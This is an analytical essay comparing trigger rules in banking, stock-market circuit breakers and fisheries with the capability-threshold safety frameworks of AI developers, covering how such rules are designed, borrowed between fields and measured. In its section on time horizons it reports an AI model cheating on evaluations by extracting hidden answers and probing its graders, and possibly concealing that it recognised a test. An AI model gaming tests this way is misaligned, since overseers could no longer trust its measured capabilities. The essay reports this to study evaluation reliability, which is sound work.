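# What Trigger Rules in Other Fields Can Teach AI Capability Commitments

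## Trigger rules and the commitments AI developers have made

A trigger rule sets in advance what response will follow when an indicator passes a threshold. Bank supervisors restrict a bank when its capital falls too low. Fishery managers cut the permitted catch when the estimated stock drops below a reference level. A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically when pressure or temperature leaves a set range. During epidemics, some health authorities have tied restrictions to counts of cases or hospital admissions. Such rules are useful where delay is harmful and the people in charge when danger arises have reasons to wait.

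Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have written trigger rules for their own products. The indicator is what a model can do, such as how much it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the response is a set of safeguards or a halt. These commitments are new and the companies keep rewriting them, whereas banking and reactor safety have decades of practice with such rules. The older fields can therefore serve as precedent regimes that AI governance might learn from, if their lessons also apply to AI.

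### The six parts of a trigger rule

Suppose a school holds football practice outdoors in summer, and the head teacher worries about heatstroke. A workable heat rule has six parts.

| Part | What it is | The school's heat rule |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The quantity that someone watches | The noon temperature beside the pitch |
| Threshold | The value that sets off the response | 35°C |
| Determiner | Whoever decides that the indicator has passed the threshold | The school nurse, who reads the thermometer |
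| Response | What must then happen | The coach moves practice into the gym |
| Default | What happens after a crossing if nobody takes a further decision | The pitch stays shut for the day |
| Escape clause | A written condition under which the school may drop the response | The head may reopen the pitch for a cup match, in writing, with a doctor present |

Arguments about trigger rules tend to focus on the threshold, but it matters at least as much who determines whether the threshold has been crossed and what happens by default. The heat rule could change completely with its threshold still at 35. If the coach, who wants to win on Saturday, takes the readings, 34.8 will probably become common. If a hot reading only starts a staff discussion, the pupils keep running until it ends, because the default is now an open pitch. If the escape clause didn't require a doctor and a written reason,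 it would soon cover ordinary practice too.

### If-then commitments

In AI, a trigger rule is usually called an "if-then commitment". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, delaying release or further development if it needs time to implement them.

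Karnofsky's worked example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, which could greatly expand the number of people able to produce and use them. He sets the threshold, which he calls a tripwire, at the point where the model's interactive advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer whose model has reached the tripwire may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them.

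Meeting only one of the conditions would achieve little. Users can "jailbreak" a model by finding patterns of dialogue that get past its training to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can undo that training, so even a perfect defence against jailbreaks offers no protection once someone steals them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky thinks this likely means pausing development when warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire.

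Part of the appeal is political. People who think the dangerous capability will arrive next year and people who think it never will can sign the same commitment, because the first group expects safeguards soon and the second expects little beyond the cost of some tests. But the agreement works only if both groups trust the tests, and the primer explains that reliable tests are hard to design. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would ask capable people without expertise to build and release a weapon, give only some of them the model, and compare the two groups' success. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless substitute, but these are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat, to learn at which steps advice helps most. Or they can give the model an exam in chemistry and biology, which was the most common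 method when Karnofsky wrote.

An exam is easier than the real task, so a model that fails it would probably make a poor weapons adviser, but passing doesn't show that a model would make a good one. Karnofsky therefore proposes a safety buffer, in which the developer responds when tests suggest that a model is close to having the capability, rather than waiting until the model clearly has it.

Karnofsky's example has an indicator, a threshold, a response and a strict default, which is that the model cannot go ahead without the safeguards. It does not specify who decides whether the threshold has been crossed. Karnofsky meant companies to try such commitments voluntarily and regulators perhaps to enforce them later, and it matters a great deal which of the two makes that decision.

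Companies took up the idea quickly, at least on paper. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them voluntarily committed to establishing similar frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had relatively detailed ones. When the French summit came, OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress and promised to update its existing framework. The update followed two months later.

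### Three safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Originally, a model that crossed a capability threshold had to move up to a stricter "AI safety level", a set of safeguards loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0, published in February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. It introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all the company's deployed models. It also dropped the earlier commitment to pause. As of July 2026, the policy in force was version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May and revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

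Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was worded less clearly than a temperature trigger such as 35°C. In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. The two could differ widely, because researchers who get twice as much done may still wait for the same scarce computers. Within six weeks, Anthropic issued version 3.1 to clarify that it meant the rate of progress.

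OpenAI wrote its first framework in 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An area qualifies only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

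Each area has two capability thresholds. At High, a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model, and security controls during development. At Critical, a model opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI needs safeguards during development even if it plans no release. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. This extra ability is commonly called uplift. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can, once connected to equipment, complete the full engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. The response at Critical is to "halt further development" until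 OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the standard. This is also a default, and on paper a strong one, because development stays halted if OpenAI does nothing.

OpenAI is the determiner. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under an escape clause summarised in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are substantive, but OpenAI itself decides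 whether it has met them.

This second version is due for replacement. In August 2026, after agents in one of its security tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. No new version had appeared by 1 December, but OpenAI had published descriptions of new practices not yet written into the framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, gives early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk, and mentions a framework still to come. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model moves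 from research to internal use and from there to release. The April 2025 text still governs, and OpenAI applied it in September when it designated a model Critical for the first time, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was the loosest of the three in its original 2024 form. Its thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, which the company defined as "capability levels at which models may pose severe risks", and one of them resembles Karnofsky's weapons adviser. The framework also listed a range of security and deployment measures but didn't tie them to specific levels. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, Google DeepMind would choose the measures for each level case by case, though it intended to map them later. If a model reached the warning point before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement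 additional protocols", such as a more precise test. The second option weakens the commitment considerably, because a developer can meet it by testing again instead of pausing. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, so the 2024 text may not match the current terms.

### Five differences from the older fields

Five features of AI might stop a lesson from banking or fisheries from carrying over.

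- Measurement is immature: Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that ruling out one of its AI research thresholds took assessments "more subjective than we would like".
- Developers assess themselves, so the company that bears the cost of a crossing also decides whether one has happened.
- Competition punishes caution, since a developer that pauses alone may lose ground to rivals that carry on.
- For much of what the frameworks promise, no outside enforcer can compel the response.
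- The technology changes fast enough to outdate the rules, and Anthropic's policy alone went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026.

California and the European Union now place legal requirements on frontier developers, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices align with them. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that the law does not require, and these still depend on the company keeping its word. The company has also begun to rely a little less on self-assessment. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research. Apollo is to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI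 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Most of the differences between AI and the older fields complicate a proposal that OpenAI made on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide capability thresholds, with developers showing that their safeguards suffice before they build more powerful systems. They cited the competitive disadvantage from OpenAI's own pause in September as a reason for common standards. They suggested measuring capability with perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other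 evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account that draws partly on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures that OpenAI has released, and the proposal does not say how anyone would enforce the limits. Easing competitive pressure through common standards therefore depends on better measurement, outside checking and an enforcer, which the older fields have and AI mostly lacks.

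Trigger rules in other fields have several features that might help with AI commitments: someone independent of the party bound by the rule decides whether the trigger has been met, responses grow stricter as the indicator worsens, and defaults stay in force unless someone deliberately lifts them. Which of these still work when the measurements are disputed, the developer judges itself, rivals are close behind, enforcement is weak and the thresholds need rewriting every few months?

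## When a lesson from one field holds in another

Applying lessons from banks or stock exchanges to AI commitments requires arguing from analogy. We know that two fields are alike in some respects and that one has a further feature, and we infer that the other probably has it too, or would gain from adopting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls the field with the known result the "source" and the field in question the "target". Here the precedent regimes are the sources and AI is the target.

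Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge an analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it not unreasonable to suppose that living creatures inhabited them too. The resemblances are real, but Reid had no evidence that most of them have anything to do with life.

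A closer resemblance can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes it harder for life to survive, so early Mars was more likely to have life, although it was less like Antarctica.

Matching the parts of a banking trigger rule to the parts of an AI one doesn't show that the AI version will work, even if every match is accurate. For example, it would be easy to match a bank's capital ratio with a model's test score, and the bank's supervisor with a developer's safety committee.

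### Shared causes

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations are the resemblances between the two fields. Vertical relations hold within one field, such as the causal link between early action by a supervisor and a bank's survival. Hesse required some observable resemblance between the fields and required the vertical relations to be causal. She also ruled out analogies in which the fields differ in something essential to those causal relations. For example, physicists once reasoned productively about heat by comparing it to a flowing fluid, until they found that the total amount of heat can change. By Hesse's standard the analogy then failed, because a constant total amount of fluid was central to the theory of fluid flow.

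Her requirements may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted laboratory electricity. He was right, although he had no causal account of how the twelve properties were connected to this attraction. Paul Bartha's more recent theory allows for such cases. It requires a clear connection between the shared features and the result in the source field, such as a cause, a strong correlation or, in mathematics, a proof. It also requires some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target field. A difference between the fields matters only if it would break the connection. Banks take deposits and AI developers don't, but this weakens a lesson from banking only if deposits were part of the reason the banking rule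 worked.

Neither theory supplies a formula for judging analogies. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* objects that Bartha's conditions still depend on ambiguous words such as "causal" and "critical". The philosopher John Norton denies that any general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, because each depends on particular facts about the two fields, and Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formal scheme exists. If analogies depend on such facts, anyone borrowing a rule should find out how it worked in its original field and what the new field is like. Even then, a good analogy may only justify a trial, just as Franklin ended his list by calling for the experiment.

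### A four-step test

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie reached a similar view by studying public policy. Their book *Evidence-Based Policy* is about getting from "it worked there" to "it will work here", as the LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2013) explains. They advise policymakers first to find the causal principles that link the two places, and then to look for the support factors that helped the policy work. *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) calls for evidence that the policy can play the same causal role in both places and that the new place has a complete set of the support factors. A policy that succeeded elsewhere can therefore fail if a single factor is missing.

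Hardie (2012) gives the example of security cameras. If cameras reduce crime by leading to arrests, they need enough police nearby to make an arrest likely. If they work by deterrence, it may not matter whether a court would accept the recordings. Identical cameras in two towns could therefore need different conditions to work, depending on how they reduce crime in each.

These ideas lead to a four-step test for borrowing a trigger rule. Suppose one school has a heat rule that protects its football players, and a second school wants to copy it.

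1. Name the feature. At 35°C, the first school moves practice from the pitch into the gym.
2. Name the mechanism by which it worked. Fewer pupils got heatstroke because the gym was cooler than the pitch.
3. List the support conditions, meaning the circumstances without which the feature would not have worked. The gym had to be cool, and it had to be free at practice time.
4. Check each condition in the new setting. The second school's gym has a metal roof and no ventilation, and on hot afternoons it reaches 41°C.

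The second school could copy the rule word for word and make its players worse off. It couldn't learn of this risk from the rule's text, because the first school never needed to write down that its gym was cool. The same steps apply when adapting a bank's capital tiers or a fishery's catch rule to AI.

### Circuit breakers in the United States

Stock exchanges in two countries used similar rules with very different results. A market-wide circuit breaker halts share trading when prices move by a set amount in a day. American exchanges adopted one in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in one day. The exchanges later studied the rule's history in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021).

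The present version dates from 2012 and uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, as its indicator. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The two shorter halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onward. The pauses are meant to give traders time to work out what is happening before they sell.

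For almost eight years the market never fell far enough to set off the 2012 rule. Then, as the coronavirus spread in March 2020, the S&P 500's daily fall reached 7% on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On the 16th it did so one second after the market opened. Each time, the exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities, and every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt ending. The index fell further on all four days but never reached 13%, and its largest fall was 12.18%, on the 16th.

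The working group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, found the evidence for this inconclusive when it made the rule permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). Three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, which left almost no earlier trading for comparison. Price swings also tend to be largest at the opening and to shrink during the day, so they might have shrunk without a halt. The SEC saw no sign that the halts did harm.

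This limits what another field can borrow. The American record shows that exchanges can halt a whole market, as agreed in advance, within moments of it crossing a threshold, but not that halts stop panics, which would matter most to anyone copying the rule.

Several arrangements also supported the quick halts. All the exchanges follow the same index, which an outside company calculates and publishes every second. Options exchanges must stop when the share exchanges do. Staff at the futures exchange in Chicago halt trading manually after hearing the news on a shared call. In March 2020 this took about a minute on each of the four days, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in total during those minutes. The firms that distribute market data run drills four times a year, and each exchange must join at least two. Traders also knew that they could sell again 15 minutes after a 7% fall halted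 trading.

### China's four days

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A move of more than 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of more than 7% closed the market for the day (BOFIT, 2016).

The index fell 5% on Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year. During the pause that followed, investors rushed to sell before the full closure, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). When trading resumed, volumes surged and the index's loss reached 7% in seven minutes. The same thing happened on Thursday, when the whole trading day lasted 14 minutes, not counting the pause, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. Its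 spokesman insisted that the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but conceded that its negative effect had outweighed its positive one, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

Analysts thought the two thresholds were too low and too close together. Once prices have fallen 5%, a trader who expects trading to stop at 7% has a strong reason to sell immediately, which pushes prices towards 7%. Market specialists call this the magnet effect. American exchanges had seen something like it in October 1997. Their thresholds were fixed numbers of points on the Dow, and share prices had risen so much since 1988 that those points represented only modest percentage falls. The index crossed the second threshold 24 minutes after the first halt ended, late enough in the afternoon to close the market for the day. The industry afterwards suspected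 that the low, closely spaced thresholds and the prospect of closure had added to the selling.

| | US, October 1997 | China, January 2016 | US, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First halt | 4.54% fall, 30 minutes | 5% move, 15 minutes | 7% fall, 15 minutes |
| Closure for the day | 7.18% fall | 7% move | 20% fall |
| Distance between them | 2.64 points | 2 points | 13 points |
| After the first halt | Closed in 24 minutes | Closed in 7 minutes on 4 January | Never reached the second halt, at 13% |

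China had several of the conditions that supported the American rule. It had an agreed index, and its rule stopped trading in shares and derivatives together in both Shanghai and Shenzhen. The clearest missing condition was a wide enough gap between the market fall that triggered a pause and the one that triggered a closure. Without that gap, the pause couldn't reassure traders, who spent it preparing to sell before the market closed.

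China's market also had no experience with the rule. After the first closure, the regulator said the circuit breaker was new and the market needed time to adapt, as Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge* reported. Inexperience may have contributed, but it explains less than the spacing does. The American rule was nine years old in 1997 and still ran into trouble. In March 2020, by contrast, few traders can have remembered a market-wide halt, though they did have the drills.

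Other factors also pushed prices down that week. Xie and Yiu (2016), in *Black debut as China markets suspend business after 7 per cent fall*, reported that investors were frightened because a ban on share sales by major shareholders was due to expire that Friday, and that poor economic data had pulled down markets across the region. Prices might have fallen a long way even without a circuit breaker, so the rush during the pause is better evidence against the rule than the size of the fall.

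### Famous cases and failed ones

One objection to learning from precedents is that people choose them because they are famous. A rule becomes famous when something dramatic happens, such as a crash or a 14-minute trading day, while a rule that prevents trouble may never make the news. The sample is therefore skewed toward rules associated with dramatic events.

The objection is decisive for some purposes, since a handful of celebrated cases cannot show how often trigger rules succeed. The four-step test requires less evidence, because one well-documented case can show how a rule worked and what it relied on. The best protection against a misleading story is to also study the uneventful parts of the same regime's history. In May 2010, American stock prices dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes. The circuit breaker did nothing because its first threshold was 10%, so a history that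 covered only the halts would leave this episode out. Yet this episode led the exchanges to lower the threshold to 7%.

A second objection is that failed precedents may teach more than successful ones. When a rule works, the conditions it depends on are all in place, so they are easy to overlook. China's failure revealed a condition that would have been easy to miss in the American success of 2020.

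I'd say this is half right, but a failure usually has several possible causes, and it is easy to copy the wrong warning.

In 2016, members of a committee advising the SEC proposed raising the first threshold for halting American stock trading from a 7% fall back to 10%, citing the rush to sell in China as losses there approached 7%. But a 7% fall closed China's market for the day, whereas in the United States it paused trading for only 15 minutes.

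The first real evidence on the American version came in March 2020. On March 11 the S&P 500 fell 6.07% but rebounded before reaching 7%, and after each of the four halts it stopped short of 13%. The working group found no magnet effect at either level, and its one member who had also served on the advisory subcommittee agreed. Five days of trading are limited evidence, and they don't show what would happen at the 20% level, where the American rule closes the market and a rush like China's would be most likely. We can learn most from a failure when a similar rule has succeeded elsewhere, because the differences between the two narrow down the possible causes.

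### Checking the conditions in AI

Earlier work on applying other industries' methods to AI covered some of these steps. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten risk assessment techniques, drawing on finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. One was the Delphi technique, a way to collect and combine forecasts from experts, who can remain anonymous. Another was bow tie analysis, a diagram of a risk's causes and consequences and the controls meant to prevent or contain it.

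They started from an international standard on risk assessment, added popular techniques from the literature, and kept those suited to catastrophic risks from AI. A technique had to apply to harms to society, not just a company's own losses, and they favoured techniques that could handle rare but extreme events. They left out techniques designed to assess the reliability of hardware or of people doing routine tasks. This resembles the fourth step, since it removes methods whose original purpose doesn't match the new field.

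But Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques without testing whether any of them made an AI developer's decisions safer. They explained how each technique works, discussed its benefits and limits, and suggested how developers could use it. They warned that the techniques would not be sufficient for catastrophic risks. They also focused on how to assess risk rather than how to respond to it. They noted that companies need structures to make assessments affect decisions, and a trigger rule is one such structure.

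In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compared AI safety frameworks more directly with a trigger regime. Chinese law divides emergency response into four phases, and they show that the frameworks match the first two, prevention and monitoring. They recommend that Chinese regulators make such frameworks mandatory. The match is evidence that the frameworks would fit into existing Chinese institutions. Whether they would prevent an emergency depends on how the phases have worked for floods or epidemics and on whether the same supports exist for AI.

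For circuit breakers, the fourth step identifies two problems in AI. The magnet effect has a plausible counterpart, because a developer that expects a test result to block a release has a reason to release the model before the test. A developer's framework also binds only that developer, whereas the American exchanges all stop trading together.

A more basic difficulty is defining the indicator precisely. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collected criticisms of the developers' early frameworks and found that researchers considered the capability thresholds too loosely defined to work as triggers or for outsiders to verify. One example was OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which observers could reasonably interpret in different ways. OpenAI has since rewritten that threshold, but the new wording, "meaningful counterfactual assistance",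 still requires someone to judge what is meaningful. Pistillo cites a British government recommendation that thresholds should be specific enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has met them. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 easily meets that standard, but two competent experts can read the same AI test results and disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

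## Measuring AI capability when tests are immature and disputed

Experts who disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold may do so because they disagree about the test. They may doubt its validity (whether it measures the dangerous ability at all), its reliability (whether it gives the same result when repeated or run by a different tester), or the elicitation (the work of drawing out everything the model can do).

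The school's heat rule has mild problems of validity and reliability. Air temperature is an imperfect guide to heatstroke risk, because a humid day at 32°C can be more dangerous than a dry one at 35°C. A thermometer also reads higher in the sun than in the shade. The rule has no elicitation problem, because reading a thermometer takes no special skill. An AI model, however, can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools, and the score is the same either way. Poor elicitation therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is, so a rule that relies on the score triggers late.

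### What a safety level measures

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treated version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy as a measurement model. Social scientists use such models to infer something they cannot observe from things they can, such as an offender's risk of reoffending from criminal history and drug involvement. On this reading, Anthropic assigned a safety level by inferring catastrophic risk from evidence that included scores on weapons-related tasks and the results of red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The level is valid if it reflects the real risk, and reliable if different evaluators would assign the same one.

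Kasirzadeh doubted the validity of levels that depend heavily on red-teaming. A red team finds only what its members have the skill and imagination to look for, and nobody can try every input users might type. After a model's release, people can also add software that extends its abilities. The policy also assessed models one at a time, although an attacker could combine several that each fall below the threshold.

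In the policy's definition of a catastrophe, Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples, but no rigorous reason for drawing the line there. A company can argue for a higher figure and so place its own model at a lower level. The definition also covered only damage that came "directly" from a model, which left out disasters that AI helps to cause through a longer chain of events.

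Anthropic has replaced that version several times, but the measurement problems extend beyond one company. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, states that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, may reward skill at taking tests instead of the ability they are supposed to measure, and their results may not carry over to real use.

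### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

These weaknesses mattered less while models were failing the tests. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from January 2025, explained that developers had been justifying releases by their models' inability to do dangerous things. But models then began to score higher. Researchers released LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. As Karnofsky's primer explained, passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous, so testers needed tests closer to the real task.

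Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the experiment in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. At random, 77 were assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 used the internet with language models blocked. Nobody received a protocol or any training beyond safety and a general course on using language models. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

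The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with access to AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of the people with models and 18.8% of the others would finish. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

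The trial is evidence against using written benchmarks to measure what novices can do. Models that outscore experts on biology questions gave novices modest help in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest this is partly because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and can recognise a bad answer. A novice may not know what to ask or when to distrust the reply, and the models often supplied incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

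Poor elicitation may also explain part of the gap. Participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. But people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since more skilled users or better tools might get more out of the same models. However, the trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, who would first have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory.

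OpenAI would have trouble deciding from this trial whether the models met its High threshold for biology. The control group is a reasonable match for the threshold's baseline, the tools of 2021, because it had the internet but no language models. But the 95% range runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of success, and someone would still have to decide whether a factor of 1.4 counts as "meaningful" assistance. Participants also got GPT-5 with only about two weeks left, and the paper appeared six months after the trial ended.

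Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". When it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it explained that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to support a strong argument that the risk was high. The company had also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

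A rule with a single threshold works best if someone can tell when a model crosses it. Nobody can tell while a model is in the zone of ambiguity, and a model may stay there for its whole commercial life.

### Three time horizons for one model

Software skills ought to be easier to measure, because testers can run and score the tasks on a computer. The evaluation group METR summarises them as a time horizon. It gives a model tasks that take people from a few minutes to about a day, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

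In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

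The result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of attempts. That is a failure of reliability, since evaluators who chose different scoring rules would report very different results for the same model. Cheating also raises a question of validity, because finding a hidden answer takes real skill, but not the skill the task was supposed to measure. And if evaluators score a cheating attempt as a failure, they still don't know whether the model could have done the task honestly, which is an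 elicitation problem. METR thinks the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI suggested that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of existing models. That conclusion may well be right, but a trend is a poor substitute for a measurement in a trigger rule, because it is most important for the rule to catch a model that breaks the trend.

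OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Future models may be harder to test if they recognise a test and behave differently during it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found Sol far less likely than GPT-5.5 to state that it was being tested. Sol may have recognised tests less often, or it may have recognised them and left this out of its written reasoning. If it left this out, testers have lost one of their few ways to check whether a model recognises a test.

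### Fish stocks and the uncertainty buffer

Trigger rules can suit fields without settled measurements. Fisheries use them even though nobody can count the fish in the sea. Scientists instead estimate a stock by fitting a mathematical model to catches, surveys and the ages of sampled fish.

Estimates of the same fish stock can differ widely. Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, looked at 15 assessments of Pacific whiting, one of the best-studied fish off the American west coast. Their estimates of the spawning stock in 1985 ranged from 1.2 million to 5.9 million tonnes. The assessments used different model structures, assumptions, data and software, and the members of the review panels also changed.

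Ralston and colleagues then compared two kinds of error across 17 stocks. The error that each assessment calculated for its own estimate averaged 18%, while the variation between successive assessments of the same stock was about twice that, at 37%. The gap was widest for the shortspine thornyhead, a kind of rockfish. Its latest assessment calculated an error of 9%, as low as any in the study, but its three assessments differed from each other more than those of any other stock.

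METR's results show the same pattern. Its standard method gives an interval of 5 to 40 hours, but this assumes that the method has scored cheating correctly. If cheating is scored differently, the estimate falls far outside the interval. An evaluator's stated margin of error can therefore be much too small to serve as a safety buffer.

American fishery managers set catch limits even when their estimates are uncertain. In 2006, Congress required annual catch limits, and the guidelines that followed require managers to account for scientific uncertainty when setting those limits. Scientists first estimate the overfishing limit, which is the catch expected from fishing the current stock at the rate that gives the largest sustainable yield. The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fishing off the West Coast, then multiplies this estimate by a buffer factor to get the highest catch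 it may allow.

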